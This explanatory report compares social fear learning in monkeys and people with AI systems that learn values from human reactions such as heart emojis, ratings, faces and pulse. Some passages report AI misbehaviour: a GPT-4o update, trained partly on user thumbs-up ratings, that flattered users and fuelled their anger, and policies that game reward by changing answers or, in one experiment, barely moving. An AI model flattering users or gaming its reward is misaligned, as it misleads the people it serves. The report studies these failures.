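# What social fear learning implies for AI that learns values from human reactions

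## Learning what to avoid from other people's reactions

In social fear learning, a person or animal comes to fear something by watching how others react to it. Psychologists began studying it in people in the early 1960s, and later in monkeys and rodents. For example, Olsson, Pärnamets and colleagues (2018) recount in *Social learning of threat and safety* that rhesus monkeys raised in cages developed a lasting fear of snakes after seeing another monkey's look of distress only once.

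AI companies have begun to train their systems on human reactions too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to produce the sort of answer that users mark with a heart emoji. A heart signals approval rather than alarm, but a system that learns which answers get hearts also learns which to avoid.

Social fear learning superficially resembles the way an AI learns values from human reactions. In both cases, a learner sees someone react to something, then approaches or avoids it without having tested it. Psychologists have studied for decades when this works, which fears pass most easily between individuals, and how people come to fear harmless things. How much of what they found applies to a chatbot?

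### Three routes to fear

In the simplest kind of fear learning, the learner itself gets hurt. An experimenter plays a rat a tone and then gives it a mild shock, and after a few repetitions the tone alone frightens the rat. Psychologists call this fear conditioning, and Phelps and Banaji (2006), in *Animal Models of Human Attitudes*, use it as a starting point for explaining how people pick up racial attitudes. The tone is called the conditioned stimulus, and the shock the unconditioned stimulus. This report calls the conditioned stimulus a *cue*, and uses the word for any object, situation or piece of text that a reaction appears to be about. An *aversion* is a learned tendency to fear a cue, avoid it or assign it a low value.

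Most early learning about danger happens without direct harm, unlike in the usual example from outside the laboratory, where a dog bite leaves someone afraid of dogs. Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner (2021) point out in *Watch and Learn* that toddlers learn fire is dangerous without being badly burned, because their caretakers keep warning them away from the stove.

The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that people acquire fears through direct experience, observation or instruction. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, a paper on fear conditioning through instructions, gives the examples of seeing someone else panic at a spider (observation) and hearing that the bites of certain spiders are lethal (instruction).

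In *observational conditioning*, an *observer* learns to fear a cue by seeing a *demonstrator* react fearfully to it or come to harm in its presence. Researchers now mostly study this with videos. Participants watch someone receive electric shocks while a particular image is on the screen, and later they face the same image themselves.

People can learn fear from words alone. The psychologist Andy Field and his colleagues told children about Makis, a scary monster twelve feet tall with huge fangs. Afterwards, the children reported more fear of Makis, had stronger physical reactions to it and avoided it. Phelps and Banaji describe a simpler experiment in which adults heard that a blue square might come with a shock. No shock ever came, but the square still raised their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that increases with arousal.

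Learning a fear through direct experience, by watching others or from words has slightly different effects. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review that covers several species, summarises an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some cues appeared too briefly for people to notice. People who had learned by direct experience or by watching still responded to these cues, while those who had learned from words responded only to cues they could see. On that measure, learning by watching is more like learning from first-hand pain than from a verbal warning.

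### The learning rule

Conditioning has a simple mathematical description, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V_new = V + a(R − V)

V is the learner's current expectation that the cue will bring a shock, and R is what actually happens. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience can shift the expectation. V_new is the expectation afterwards. The difference R − V is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, which fits this rule to people's skin responses, sets R at 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and starts V at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one shock gives:

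V_new = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A second shock raises V by less, to 0.68, because the learner is less surprised. If the shocks stop, R is 0, the error turns negative and V falls. The fear weakens as the learner repeatedly meets the cue without harm, which psychologists call *extinction*. In rival models, the learning rate varies, so a surprising outcome on one trial makes the learner learn more on the next.

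In observation nobody shocks the learner, so something else has to take the place of R. *Learning via instructions about observations* treats the demonstrator's behaviour as a "social" unconditioned stimulus, which means that the frightened face does the work of the shock. The equation stays the same, but V now measures something different. Over many trials V settles near the average value of R. If R records shocks, V approaches the frequency of shocks. If R records frightened faces, V approaches the frequency of frightened faces, and it does so whether the cue is a viper or a garden hose. (Real observers also take account of who is reacting and why, which the equation leaves out.)

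Some machine learning methods use the same arithmetic. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for programs that learn from numerical rewards, extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule over several time steps. The model that Han and colleagues built to predict hearts also learns from prediction errors. Each answer in its data is labeled 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, and training corrects the model in proportion to the gap between the label and the probability it predicted.

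This resemblance supports few conclusions, because almost any system that learns to predict does so by reducing some error. Two learners can share that rule and still differ in which cues they pick out, how quickly they learn and what they started with.

### What people give a machine to learn from

*Value learning* refers to methods by which an AI system infers what people want or reject, so programmers don't have to specify it by hand. These methods are useful because, for many real problems, defining a valid reward function (the formula that scores each action) is as hard as solving the problem itself, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024).

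One of their running examples is a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences. If the robot records an owner putting the dishes away, that is a *demonstration*, data on what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such data to infer the goals that would explain people's behaviour. If the owner scores the robot's cleaning from 1 to 5, or says which of two attempts was better, that is *feedback*, data on what people say about an output. If the owner grimaces while the robot cleans badly, that is a *reaction*, something people show, often without meaning to teach anyone. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) makes a similar distinction. Its "implicit" feedback includes facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures that occur naturally and aren't intended as explicit communication.

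In fear research, a demonstrator need not intend to demonstrate anything, so the owner is a demonstrator in all three cases, including the one with the grimace.

Reactions need more interpretation than ratings do. In Metz and colleagues' scheme, a system has to translate a raw measurement into a target, meaning the piece of behaviour the signal is about, and a value, meaning how good or bad that behaviour was. This is trivial with a button or a slider, but with a grimace the system needs a statistical model to guess, and the person may be reacting to something unrelated, such as a text message. A monkey watching another monkey's frightened face has the same difficulty, since it must work out what the other monkey is looking at.

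With chatbots, feedback and reactions are harder to tell apart. Users tap a heart deliberately, but Han and colleagues noticed that they often do it to end a conversation warmly, which is hardly a judgment of the last answer. Follow-up messages are similar. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The user presumably wants a better reply and isn't trying to improve the model, but the method still uses the complaint as a training signal.

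### Where the two procedures match

The parts of a fear experiment and of training on reactions correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | Fear experiment | Training on reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | The monkey or person who reacts to the cue | The user or rater who reacts to an answer |
| Observer | The monkey or person who watches | The reward model and, through it, the policy |
| Cue | A snake, or a shape on a screen | An answer that the system itself produced |
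| Reaction | A frightened face, a flinch | A heart, a thumbs-down, a complaint |
| Actual harm | A bite or a shock | **Often empty:** no record of whether the answer did harm |

The comparison between monkeys and machine training is loose in two places. In machine training, the observer is usually a pair of models. A *reward model* learns to predict human judgements or reactions, and developers use its score to train the *policy*, the system that produces the answers. A single monkey does both jobs. The cue also differs, because the policy writes what people react to. A monkey can't change the snake to make its neighbour react more calmly, but a policy can keep changing its answers until the score goes up.

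The gap in the harm row is the more serious difference. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls the shocks and knows which cue is dangerous, even if the observer never finds out. The experimenter can therefore tell a sound aversion from a *mistaken aversion*, one whose cue is harmless or no longer harmful. People who train a chatbot on reactions usually can't check this. Each example in the data behind Han and colleagues' heart-predicting model includes the recent conversation, the answer, and whether the user left a heart, but not whether the advice worked. The team also added a separate reward model for safety, but it learned from expert annotators. Their judgements are probably better informed than a passing user's, but they aren't observations of actual harm.

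An AI cannot directly observe even the user's own satisfaction. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual users, treats satisfaction as a hidden quantity for which behaviour gives only indirect evidence. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether advice is harmless, because a user can be delighted with bad medical advice.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025. It had updated its GPT-4o model using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings probably contributed, alongside other changes made at the same time. A small group of users had seemed to like the model before its release, but the company withdrew it within days of launch.

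Some kinds of training do have entries in the harm row. A program crash or a glass broken by a robot, for example, can be observed directly. Metz and colleagues also note that where only taste is at stake, a true reward function might not exist, in which case the missing entry matters little. The missing entry is a problem for medical, legal or personal advice, where an answer can do real damage that never reaches the training data.

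### Three things an observer may acquire

Suppose an observer watches a demonstrator recoil from a blue square. The observer may learn any of three things: to expect a recoil when a blue square appears, to avoid the square, or that the square comes with a shock, which is the reason to avoid it. These are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in everyday life.

Studies of patients with brain damage suggest that conscious knowledge of a threat and physical responses to it can occur separately. Phelps and Banaji describe SP, who had lost the use of the amygdala, a deep brain structure central to learned fear, on both sides of the brain. SP saw a blue square several times with a mild shock to the wrist. The shock produced a normal skin response, but the square never came to produce one, even though SP understood that the square signaled a shock and said, "I knew it was going to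 happen." By contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports conscious memory of events, respond physically to the cue but can't say what happened to them.

A similar split may occur in healthy observers. Albert, Benke and Melzig (2026), in *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, showed 74 people a film of a calm demonstrator, a frightened demonstrator or an empty seat. In the films with a demonstrator, the demonstrator's breathing was often restricted when one of two shapes appeared. Viewers of either demonstrator learned which shape predicted breathlessness. All participants then experienced the restricted breathing themselves, and only those who had watched the frightened demonstrator startled more at the dangerous shape than at the safe one. This is only tentative evidence, because the groups were small, this part of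 the analysis was exploratory, and skin responses and stated expectations showed learning in all three groups.

People can show a raised skin response or a stronger startle without avoiding anything. *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (2019) notes that most earlier research had measured arousal rather than active behaviour. Its three experiments, with 120 people, linked what participants had learned socially to the choices they then made.

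Knowing the reason to avoid something matters mostly when circumstances change. Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, distinguish two kinds of learning. Model-free learning is reflexive, runs on past experience and resists change. Model-based learning relies on an internal picture of the environment, which a person can update without new experience. Someone who avoids the blue square because of the shock can relax on hearing that the shock generator is unplugged, while someone who learned only to avoid the square may go on avoiding it.

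In machine training, the reward model learns to predict people's reactions and the policy learns what to avoid. A heart or a missing heart is recorded as a single digit, so it gives neither of them a reason, though a complaint in words may. A language model may also have reasons from elsewhere, because its training text is full of them and because developers can give it written principles, which are the closest machine equivalent to Rachman's route of instruction. When a model declines to answer, the refusal alone doesn't show whether any such reason influenced it, so researchers have to test for that.

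"Fear" is therefore an awkward word to apply to a machine. Even in people it covers a bodily response, a spoken report and a way of behaving, and SP gave the report without having the bodily response. For an AI system, the word can safely mean only learned avoidance, in which training has made the system less likely to produce or choose something. Using the word this way doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

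## How people and animals come to fear what others fear

In a 1980 experiment, most wild-reared rhesus monkeys showed considerable fear of snakes, even toy and model ones, while most laboratory-reared monkeys reacted very mildly. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, Mineka, Keir and Price compared ten monkeys of each kind and measured fear by whether a monkey would approach food on the far side of a snake and by how disturbed it became.

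That comparison doesn't show how the wild monkeys came to fear snakes. They might have narrowly escaped from one, or they might have seen other monkeys panic.

In 1984 Mineka, Davidson, Cook and Keir tested whether monkeys could come to fear snakes just by watching other monkeys react fearfully to them. Six young laboratory-reared monkeys that weren't afraid of snakes watched their wild-reared parents react fearfully to real, toy and model snakes and calmly to neutral objects. Five of the six became intensely afraid of snakes, although no snake had hurt them. Their fear hadn't diminished three months later, according to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*. The sample was small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance, because laboratory-reared monkeys rarely show a strong fear of snakes.

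The learning can also be very fast. Mineka and Cook reported in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 1993 that observers acquired a significant fear of snakes after watching for one session. Snakes may be especially easy to learn to fear, though. Fear was much harder to pass on when Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers instead of toy snakes (*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, 1989).

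### The procedure with people

Experiments with people usually replace the snake with a coloured shape and the wild-reared parent with a stranger on film. They have two phases.

In the first phase, the participant watches a film of a demonstrator sitting in front of a screen that shows two cues, one at a time, for instance a yellow square and a blue one. The demonstrator often gets an electric shock when the yellow square appears, and flinches, but never gets one with the blue square. Yellow is then the danger cue and blue the safe cue. The experimenters swap the colours for half of the participants in case people dislike yellow.

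In the second phase, the participant sees the two squares without the demonstrator. The participant often wears electrodes and believes that a shock is possible, but receives none, because after even one real shock the participant could learn from pain instead of from the film.

The experimenters measure the participant's response to each square and subtract one from the other. Someone nervous about being in a laboratory will respond strongly to both squares, so the subtraction removes that general nervousness and leaves the difference that the film made.

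Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning involves the amygdala*, used a more elaborate version to test whether observers also learn when a harm will come. They told participants that they would see a patient trying out a precise but painful way of measuring blood pressure. In fact, the cuff on the patient's arm hid a device that gave painful heat. On the patient's screen, a slider took 24 seconds to move along one of three bars, each partly coloured. On one bar, the pain came as the slider crossed the coloured part. On another it came at random moments, and on the third it never came. The researchers matched the films so that the patient seemed to suffer about as much, and for about as long, on both painful bars.

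The participants worked out this pattern without having it explained. When they later saw the bars themselves, they expected pain at the coloured part of the predictable bar. On the random bar, their expectation was already high when the slider started moving. This held for 20 people in an ordinary laboratory and again for 23 in a brain scanner, who wore a cuff like the patient's and had heard that it might do something unpleasant, though it never did. So the participants had learned from the patient's pain not just a general dislike of sliders and cuffs, but also which bar was dangerous and, where it was possible to know, at which point.

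Studies of younger observers need simpler methods. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues describe experiments in which children aged seven to ten saw pictures of unfamiliar things next to scared or neutral faces, and afterwards reported more fear of the things shown with scared faces. Researchers have tested one-year-olds using their mothers' live facial expressions, and the infants avoided things after seeing their mothers look frightened.

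### What the skin shows

Skin conductance lets researchers measure a response without relying on what participants report. Olsson and Phelps's experiment with cues too brief to notice also included cues shown long enough to recognise. For those visible cues, skin responses showed similar levels of learning in people who had received mild shocks, people who had watched someone else receive them and people who had only heard a warning. This similarity may not hold for other measures or stronger shocks.

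*The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making* (Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent and much larger experiment, in which 230 people learned about two cues socially. The participants wore electrodes and knew that the equipment could give uncomfortable shocks, but the experimenters didn't say whether it would. During the learning phase, participants' skin responded more strongly to the danger cue than to the safe one. The average difference was almost five standard errors above zero, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

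### A mild shock or an inference?

Why does the sight of someone else's fear teach the observer anything? Psychologists have two accounts.

What can be called the shock account treats the demonstrator's distress as literally a "social" unconditioned stimulus, unpleasant in itself. The observer monkey sees a snake, is alarmed by the demonstrator's face, and comes to associate the snake with that alarm. Lanzilotto, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this account in *Learning to fear novel stimuli by observing others*. They argue that learning from pain and learning from watching may differ mainly in what sets off the alarm, and that both use much of the same brain machinery.

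On the inference account, the observer uses the demonstrator's fear as information, inferring that the demonstrator has probably detected something harmful, most likely the snake. This learning does not depend on whether the observer also feels alarmed.

The accounts make different predictions when someone's alarm gives you no information about danger. Suppose you know that the person on the film is an actor who receives no shocks. The shock account predicts that a convincing scream will still teach you some fear of the yellow square. The inference account predicts that it will teach you very little, because the actor doesn't know anything about the square that you don't.

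In an experiment by Mineka and Cook, all the observer monkeys watched another monkey react fearfully to a snake, but only some of them could see the snake. Every observer became distressed in the first session. In later sessions, those who could see the snake continued to show fear, while the rest stopped reacting to the other monkey's panic.

A simple version of the shock account can't easily explain this. An electric shock goes on hurting whether or not you can see its source, so if another monkey's fear worked the same way, the observers with the blocked view should have stayed upset. Mineka and Cook answered that a demonstrator's fear is a kind of shock that wears off easily. On this view, the observers who could see the snake had become afraid of the snake itself and were no longer responding to their neighbour. The finding that one session was enough to produce a fear of snakes supports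 this view, since these observers could already have had their own fear by the second session.

A monkey that sees its neighbour panic at something hidden has good reason to worry, arguably more than one that can see where the snake is. The inference account can therefore explain why the monkey calms down only if we assume it notices that nothing bad ever follows. With that assumption, both accounts fit the result, so the experiment rules out only the crudest form of each. It does show that distress without a visible cause soon stops having much effect.

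A monkey that can't find the cause of its neighbour's fear doesn't develop an aversion to anything in particular. A reward model trained on hearts can't leave a reaction unassigned in this way, because every reaction in its data is already attached to an answer. If something else annoyed the user, the label still counts against that answer, and developers have to hope that such errors average out over many users.

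Evidence about empathy hasn't settled which account is right. If distress teaches because observers share it, people who share it more should learn more. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues reviewed the research and found mixed results. In one experiment, participants told to empathise with the demonstrator later responded more strongly to the danger cue, especially if they were already empathic. A later team repeated the procedure and found no such effect. The reviewers suspect that knowing how intense the demonstrator's emotion is matters more than sharing it, which sounds more like inference. But the shock account doesn't strictly need empathy, because a scream can be unpleasant to hear even if you feel nothing for the person screaming.

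Attention may explain some of the empathy findings. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more empathic observers looked longer at the danger cue during the film. If these observers learned more, it could be because they saw more clearly what the demonstrator was reacting to.

Faces help direct attention. According to *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*, people recognise a fearful expression faster when the eyes are turned away from them, and another person's gaze steers attention more strongly when the face looks afraid. The paper treats a fearful look to one side as a natural signal of danger. An observer can learn from it both that something is wrong and where to look, and on either account the observer needs both pieces of information.

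Other findings support different explanations. In one experiment that the reviewers describe, observers watched a friend go through the shocks. Those who had understood which cue came with the shock later showed a larger difference in bodily arousal between the two cues than those who hadn't. This favours inference, since alarm alone shouldn't depend on understanding. But when a drug blocks observers' natural opioids, the body's own painkillers, they respond more strongly to a demonstrator's distress and keep the resulting threat response for longer, as expected if watching pain resembles feeling it. Observers whose bodily arousal rises and falls with the demonstrator's also respond more strongly to the cue afterwards.

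Both accounts could be partly right. Information may be enough to create an expectation, while the demonstrator's alarm also makes the startle stronger. That would explain why only viewers of the frightened demonstrator startled more in the breathlessness experiment by Albert and colleagues, though this is only a reasonable guess.

A cleaner test would keep the demonstrator's distress the same and vary how much reason the observer has to trust it. In 2021, Skversky-Blocq and colleagues knew of no experiment on observed threats that had directly varied the demonstrator's credibility.

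Until such evidence settles the matter, it seems best to treat the accounts as describing two processes that usually occur together. A language model can plausibly do something like inference, since it can represent who is reacting and why, but it has no obvious counterpart to the jolt of alarm. A reward model's score for an answer resembles that jolt only in its effect on later behaviour.

### Brain circuits

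During fear conditioning, nerve cells in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala at first respond only to a shock. After a tone and the shock have occurred together several times, the connections that carry signals about the tone grow stronger, and the tone alone can activate the same cells. Other parts of the amygdala then pass the signal to regions that control freezing, sweating and heart rate.

Much of this circuit also takes part in social learning. The evidence from animals is the most direct, because researchers can switch off a brain region and see what changes. Lanzilotto and colleagues review several such experiments. Infant rodents normally pick up fears from their mothers, but inactivating the basolateral part of the amygdala, which contains the lateral nucleus, impairs this transmission. Mice that watch other mice receive repeated foot shocks show less fear if researchers have switched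 off certain nuclei of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Rodents also stop catching fear from another animal's ultrasonic distress calls when researchers inactivate the part of the thalamus that handles sound, presumably because they can no longer process the calls.

The same review proposes that visual information can bypass the visual cortex and reach the amygdala through two older structures, the superior colliculus and the pulvinar. Electrodes in human patients have picked up responses to fearful faces in the lateral amygdala after about 70 milliseconds, while comparable responses in the visual cortex take around 170. That would be fast enough for a frightened face to alarm an observer before they have worked out what it means, which fits the shock account. These experiments did not test whether people learned to fear anything, so the shortcut's role in social fear learning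 is still a hypothesis.

In people, researchers mostly have to rely on brain scans, which show where activity rises but can't establish that a region is necessary. According to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, scans show activity in the amygdala, the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex whether people learn to fear something by watching others, by being told about it or by receiving shocks themselves. The insula helps register the state of the body, and the cingulate region responds to pain and conflict, among other things.

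In the scans by Knobloch and colleagues, the amygdala's response to the coloured part of the predictable bar declined steadily over the trials, which fits a region that is most active while there is still something to learn. But the amygdala, insula and hippocampus responded more to the patient's pain when it was predictable than when it was random. Under a simple prediction-error rule, they should respond less to predictable pain because it is less surprising. The scans don't necessarily contradict the rule, because the pain largely overlapped with the coloured part of the predictable bar and the scanner may have picked up responses to both.

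Instructions seem to affect only some of the brain regions that learn about threats. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, one image came with a shock on 30% of trials, another never did, and the two swapped roles three times. The experimenters told one group about each swap, while the other group had to find out for themselves. The instructions changed how the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, regions that track value, responded to the images, but did not change learning in the amygdala. A person can therefore know that a cue has become safe while the amygdala keeps responding to it as it did before.

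### From fear to choice

A raised skin response has little consequence for a person, but avoidance can make them give up something useful, such as the shortest way home. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, built a small computer game to study this problem.

The 89 participants took part online. On the first day, they watched a film in which a demonstrator received shocks with one colour (the danger colour) but not with another (the safe colour). Afterwards, they rated the danger colour as more frightening, uncomfortable and arousing. The next day, after a reminder of what they had seen, they had to cross a grid from start to goal 20 times, clicking from tile to tile. Each route passed through a barrier with two doors, one in the danger colour and one in the safe colour. The route through the safe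 door was always one step longer. In the easier version of the grid, the best route took seven steps through the danger door and eight through the safe door.

On the first attempt, 52% of participants went through the safe door and 32% through the danger door, while most of the others tried both. Behaviour varied widely after that. Thirteen participants never used the danger door, and six never avoided it. Participants who had rated the danger colour as more uncomfortable were more likely to avoid the danger door, but fear ratings made no detectable difference. On a longer grid, where every route was more tiring, people used the danger door more often, even though the safe route was still only one step longer.

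Avoiding the danger colour took only a single click, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much people would give up when the stakes are real. Some participants may also have avoided the colour because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Still, the thirteen who always avoided the danger door had no chance to learn that nothing bad ever happened there.

People also give up rewards to avoid cues they learned to fear firsthand rather than from others. In *Acquisition of behavioral avoidance*, Pittig and colleagues (2014) conditioned 30 people to fear a cue by pairing it with an unpleasant stimulus, then gave them a gambling task in which the better bet carried that cue. These participants avoided the better bet more and won less than a comparison group of 25 people who gambled with unfamiliar cues.

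None of this shows what happens when a socially learned fear is wrong and acting on it hurts. Björn Lindström, Armita Golkar and colleagues studied this in *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (2019). Karolinska Institutet's *Social threat learning influences our decisions* (2019) describes the study's design.

All 120 participants first learned to associate one of two neutral images with electric shocks. One group received the shocks themselves, another watched a film of someone else receiving them, and the third was only told which image to associate with a shock. Everyone then chose repeatedly between the same two images. Either choice could now bring a real shock, and the task was to get as few as possible.

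For half of the participants, the image they had learned to fear did carry the higher risk. For the other half, the researchers had reversed the risks, so that image was the safer choice. Participants who learned only from the shocks of the second phase would do equally well in either group, so any gap between the groups must come from the first phase.

Karolinska Institutet describes the gap as just as large after a film or a verbal warning as after real shocks. Misled participants kept avoiding the image they had learned to fear, even though this brought them more shocks. The paper calls this transfer of learned fear to behavior "surprisingly inflexible".

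I would not rely too much on "just as large". With 120 people in three groups, each split in two, a moderate difference between the kinds of learning could easily go unnoticed. I am more confident that secondhand lessons affected choices at all when participants were getting firsthand evidence against them.

The researchers also fitted mathematical models of learning to the choices. The models indicated that observed and instructed threats influenced decisions through different mechanisms, even though the behaviour looked much the same. The team didn't measure brain activity, so any link to separate brain systems was still speculation.

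In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making* (Kang, Golkar and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers scanned the brains of 44 people who learned by observation. Half again saw an accurate film and the rest a misleading one. In a control condition, participants saw the two images equally often beforehand, but without a demonstrator. Participants chose better after an accurate film than after a misleading one. The control condition produced no such difference, so familiarity with the images alone can't explain it.

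Their model keeps two running expectations for each image, one from the film and one from the participant's own shocks, and mixes them. In simplified form:

D = w × O + (1 − w) × E

D is how dangerous the image seems at the moment of choice, O is the expectation from observation, E is the expectation from experience, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that image A always brought a shock in the film and image B never did, so O is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the participant's own experience A brings a shock 30% of the time and B 70%. With a weight of 0.4, the two images come out as follows:

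A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

B: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The participant picks B, which is more than twice as likely as A to give a shock. With a weight of 0.2, the figures become 0.44 and 0.56, and the participant picks A. (The numbers are invented.) Someone can therefore have an accurate record of their own shocks and still choose badly, because the film still influences their choice.

This mixed model explained the choices better than models that used only the participants' own experience. Participants gave the film more weight when their periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in pain and defence, had more closely tracked surprising shocks to the demonstrator. The correlation of 0.43 is moderate and the sample was small, but it connects brain activity in the watching phase to the choices that followed.

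The larger experiment by Selbing and colleagues gives a better idea of how large and inflexible the transfer is. Participants made 35 choices before the risks were swapped and 35 after. According to the supplement, *Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision-Making*, the odds of choosing the better image in the first phase were about a third as high after a misleading lesson as after an accurate one. Midway through that phase, a typical misled participant would choose the better image roughly 74% of the time, compared with 90% for one whose lesson was accurate. Two of the three groups had gone through extinction before choosing, which made no detectable difference.

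The misled participants still chose the better image about three times out of four, and they improved with practice because their own choices gave them shocks to learn from. The false lesson made them slower and less accurate, but "inflexible" doesn't mean that experience had no effect.

After the swap, the participants whose original lesson had become true again made about 73% good choices, compared with 64% for the others. The others had just spent 35 trials confirming a lesson that was now false, so they had more to unlearn, which could explain the gap even if the first group's original lesson had not persisted.

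## How machines turn human reactions into rewards

When a participant watches a misleading film, the same brain forms an expectation from it and later acts on that expectation. In machine training, the reward model forms the expectation and a separate policy acts on it.

This arrangement lets a limited number of reactions guide a very large amount of training. It also means that training rewards the policy for changing how people react, which hardly ever happens in the fear experiments.

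### From reactions to scores

Developers first record people's reactions along with the answers that prompted them. They then train the reward model on these records to predict reactions to answers nobody has seen. In the last stage, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs no new human reactions, so the policy can train on far more answers than people could read.

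Reactions often come as comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request, a and b, and picks the better one. The usual formula for predicting the choice is:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. If both answers score the same, the difference is 0 and the predicted probability that a rater chooses answer a is 50%. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, it is about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

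The model's predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. The model can therefore rank two bad answers without indicating that both are bad.

A user who taps a heart has usually seen only one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with. For such reactions developers use a simpler yes/no version:

P(heart for a) = sigmoid(r(a))

The drawback of using a single reaction, such as a heart, is that it is less closely tied to the answer than a preference between two answers is. When a user compares two answers to the same request, the user and the conversation are the same for both, so the preference probably has something to do with the answers. A single heart could come from the user's good mood or from an earlier reply.

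Han and colleagues measured part of the accuracy lost when a model learns from single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair at random and trained a model to label the remaining answers as accepted or rejected. On new pairs, its accuracy was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs. This is encouraging, but the labels still came from raters who had seen both answers, so the test leaves out the moods and distractions that influence real heart reactions.

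### Pulses and faces

One early system used the body's fear response. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) asked four licensed drivers to steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the pulse wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

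A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view of the maze. McDuff and Kapoor then used its predictions to train a program to drive the same car:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

Depending on the experiment, the task reward was for the car's speed, its distance from the start or reaching a goal, and a crash always brought a penalty. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the program learns only from the predicted pulse, to 1, where it learns only from the task reward.

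The program learned fastest with a mixture, for example when λ was 0.25. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving, rather like the participants in the door game who never tried the danger door.

To check whether the network had learned only how close the walls were, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its predictions with a formula based on the exact distance to the wall. The car trained on predicted pulses earned more task reward and drove longer before crashing than the one trained on the formula. They suggest that the network also captured context, such as the danger of turning at high speed. However, they tried only one distance formula. The driving results also come from a network trained on one person's pulse, although the other drivers' data gave similar results.

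*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used people's live reactions to the machine's own behaviour, whereas nobody watched the earlier car while it learned. The researchers first recorded the faces of 17 people watching a simulated bus drive around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a machine would learn from them.

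Even people found these faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched recordings in which colours hid the objects' identities, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value from the viewers' faces. Five did better than chance, but only one by a margin too large to be easily explained by luck. A neural network then learned to predict the points from facial and head movements, and it ranked the objects clearly better than chance on episodes it had not been trained on.

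In a live test with ten new viewers, the bus kept a probability for each possible ranking of the objects. It updated these probabilities after each reaction and drove according to the most likely ranking. It drove better than random with nine viewers. With seven, the ranking that ended up most likely was one that leads to the best possible driving.

The network also worked, to some extent, on a different task, scoring reactions to a robot arm sorting rubbish for recycling. Averaged over the viewers, its ranking of eight sequences had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But eight sequences are very few, and all the viewers were sitting in a quiet room with nothing else to react to.

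People also react differently when they know their reactions are being used to teach a machine. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a game-playing program by pressing keys. Visitors who were told that their facial expressions would also count tended to exaggerate them, which made it easier for a network to predict their key presses from their faces. A system that learns from deliberate expressions may therefore do worse with spontaneous ones.

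### Newer systems for robots and assistants

Some recent robot research uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic signal when someone notices an error. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can among obstacles. The arm earned more reward when a decoder judged that the person watching had probably not seen an error.

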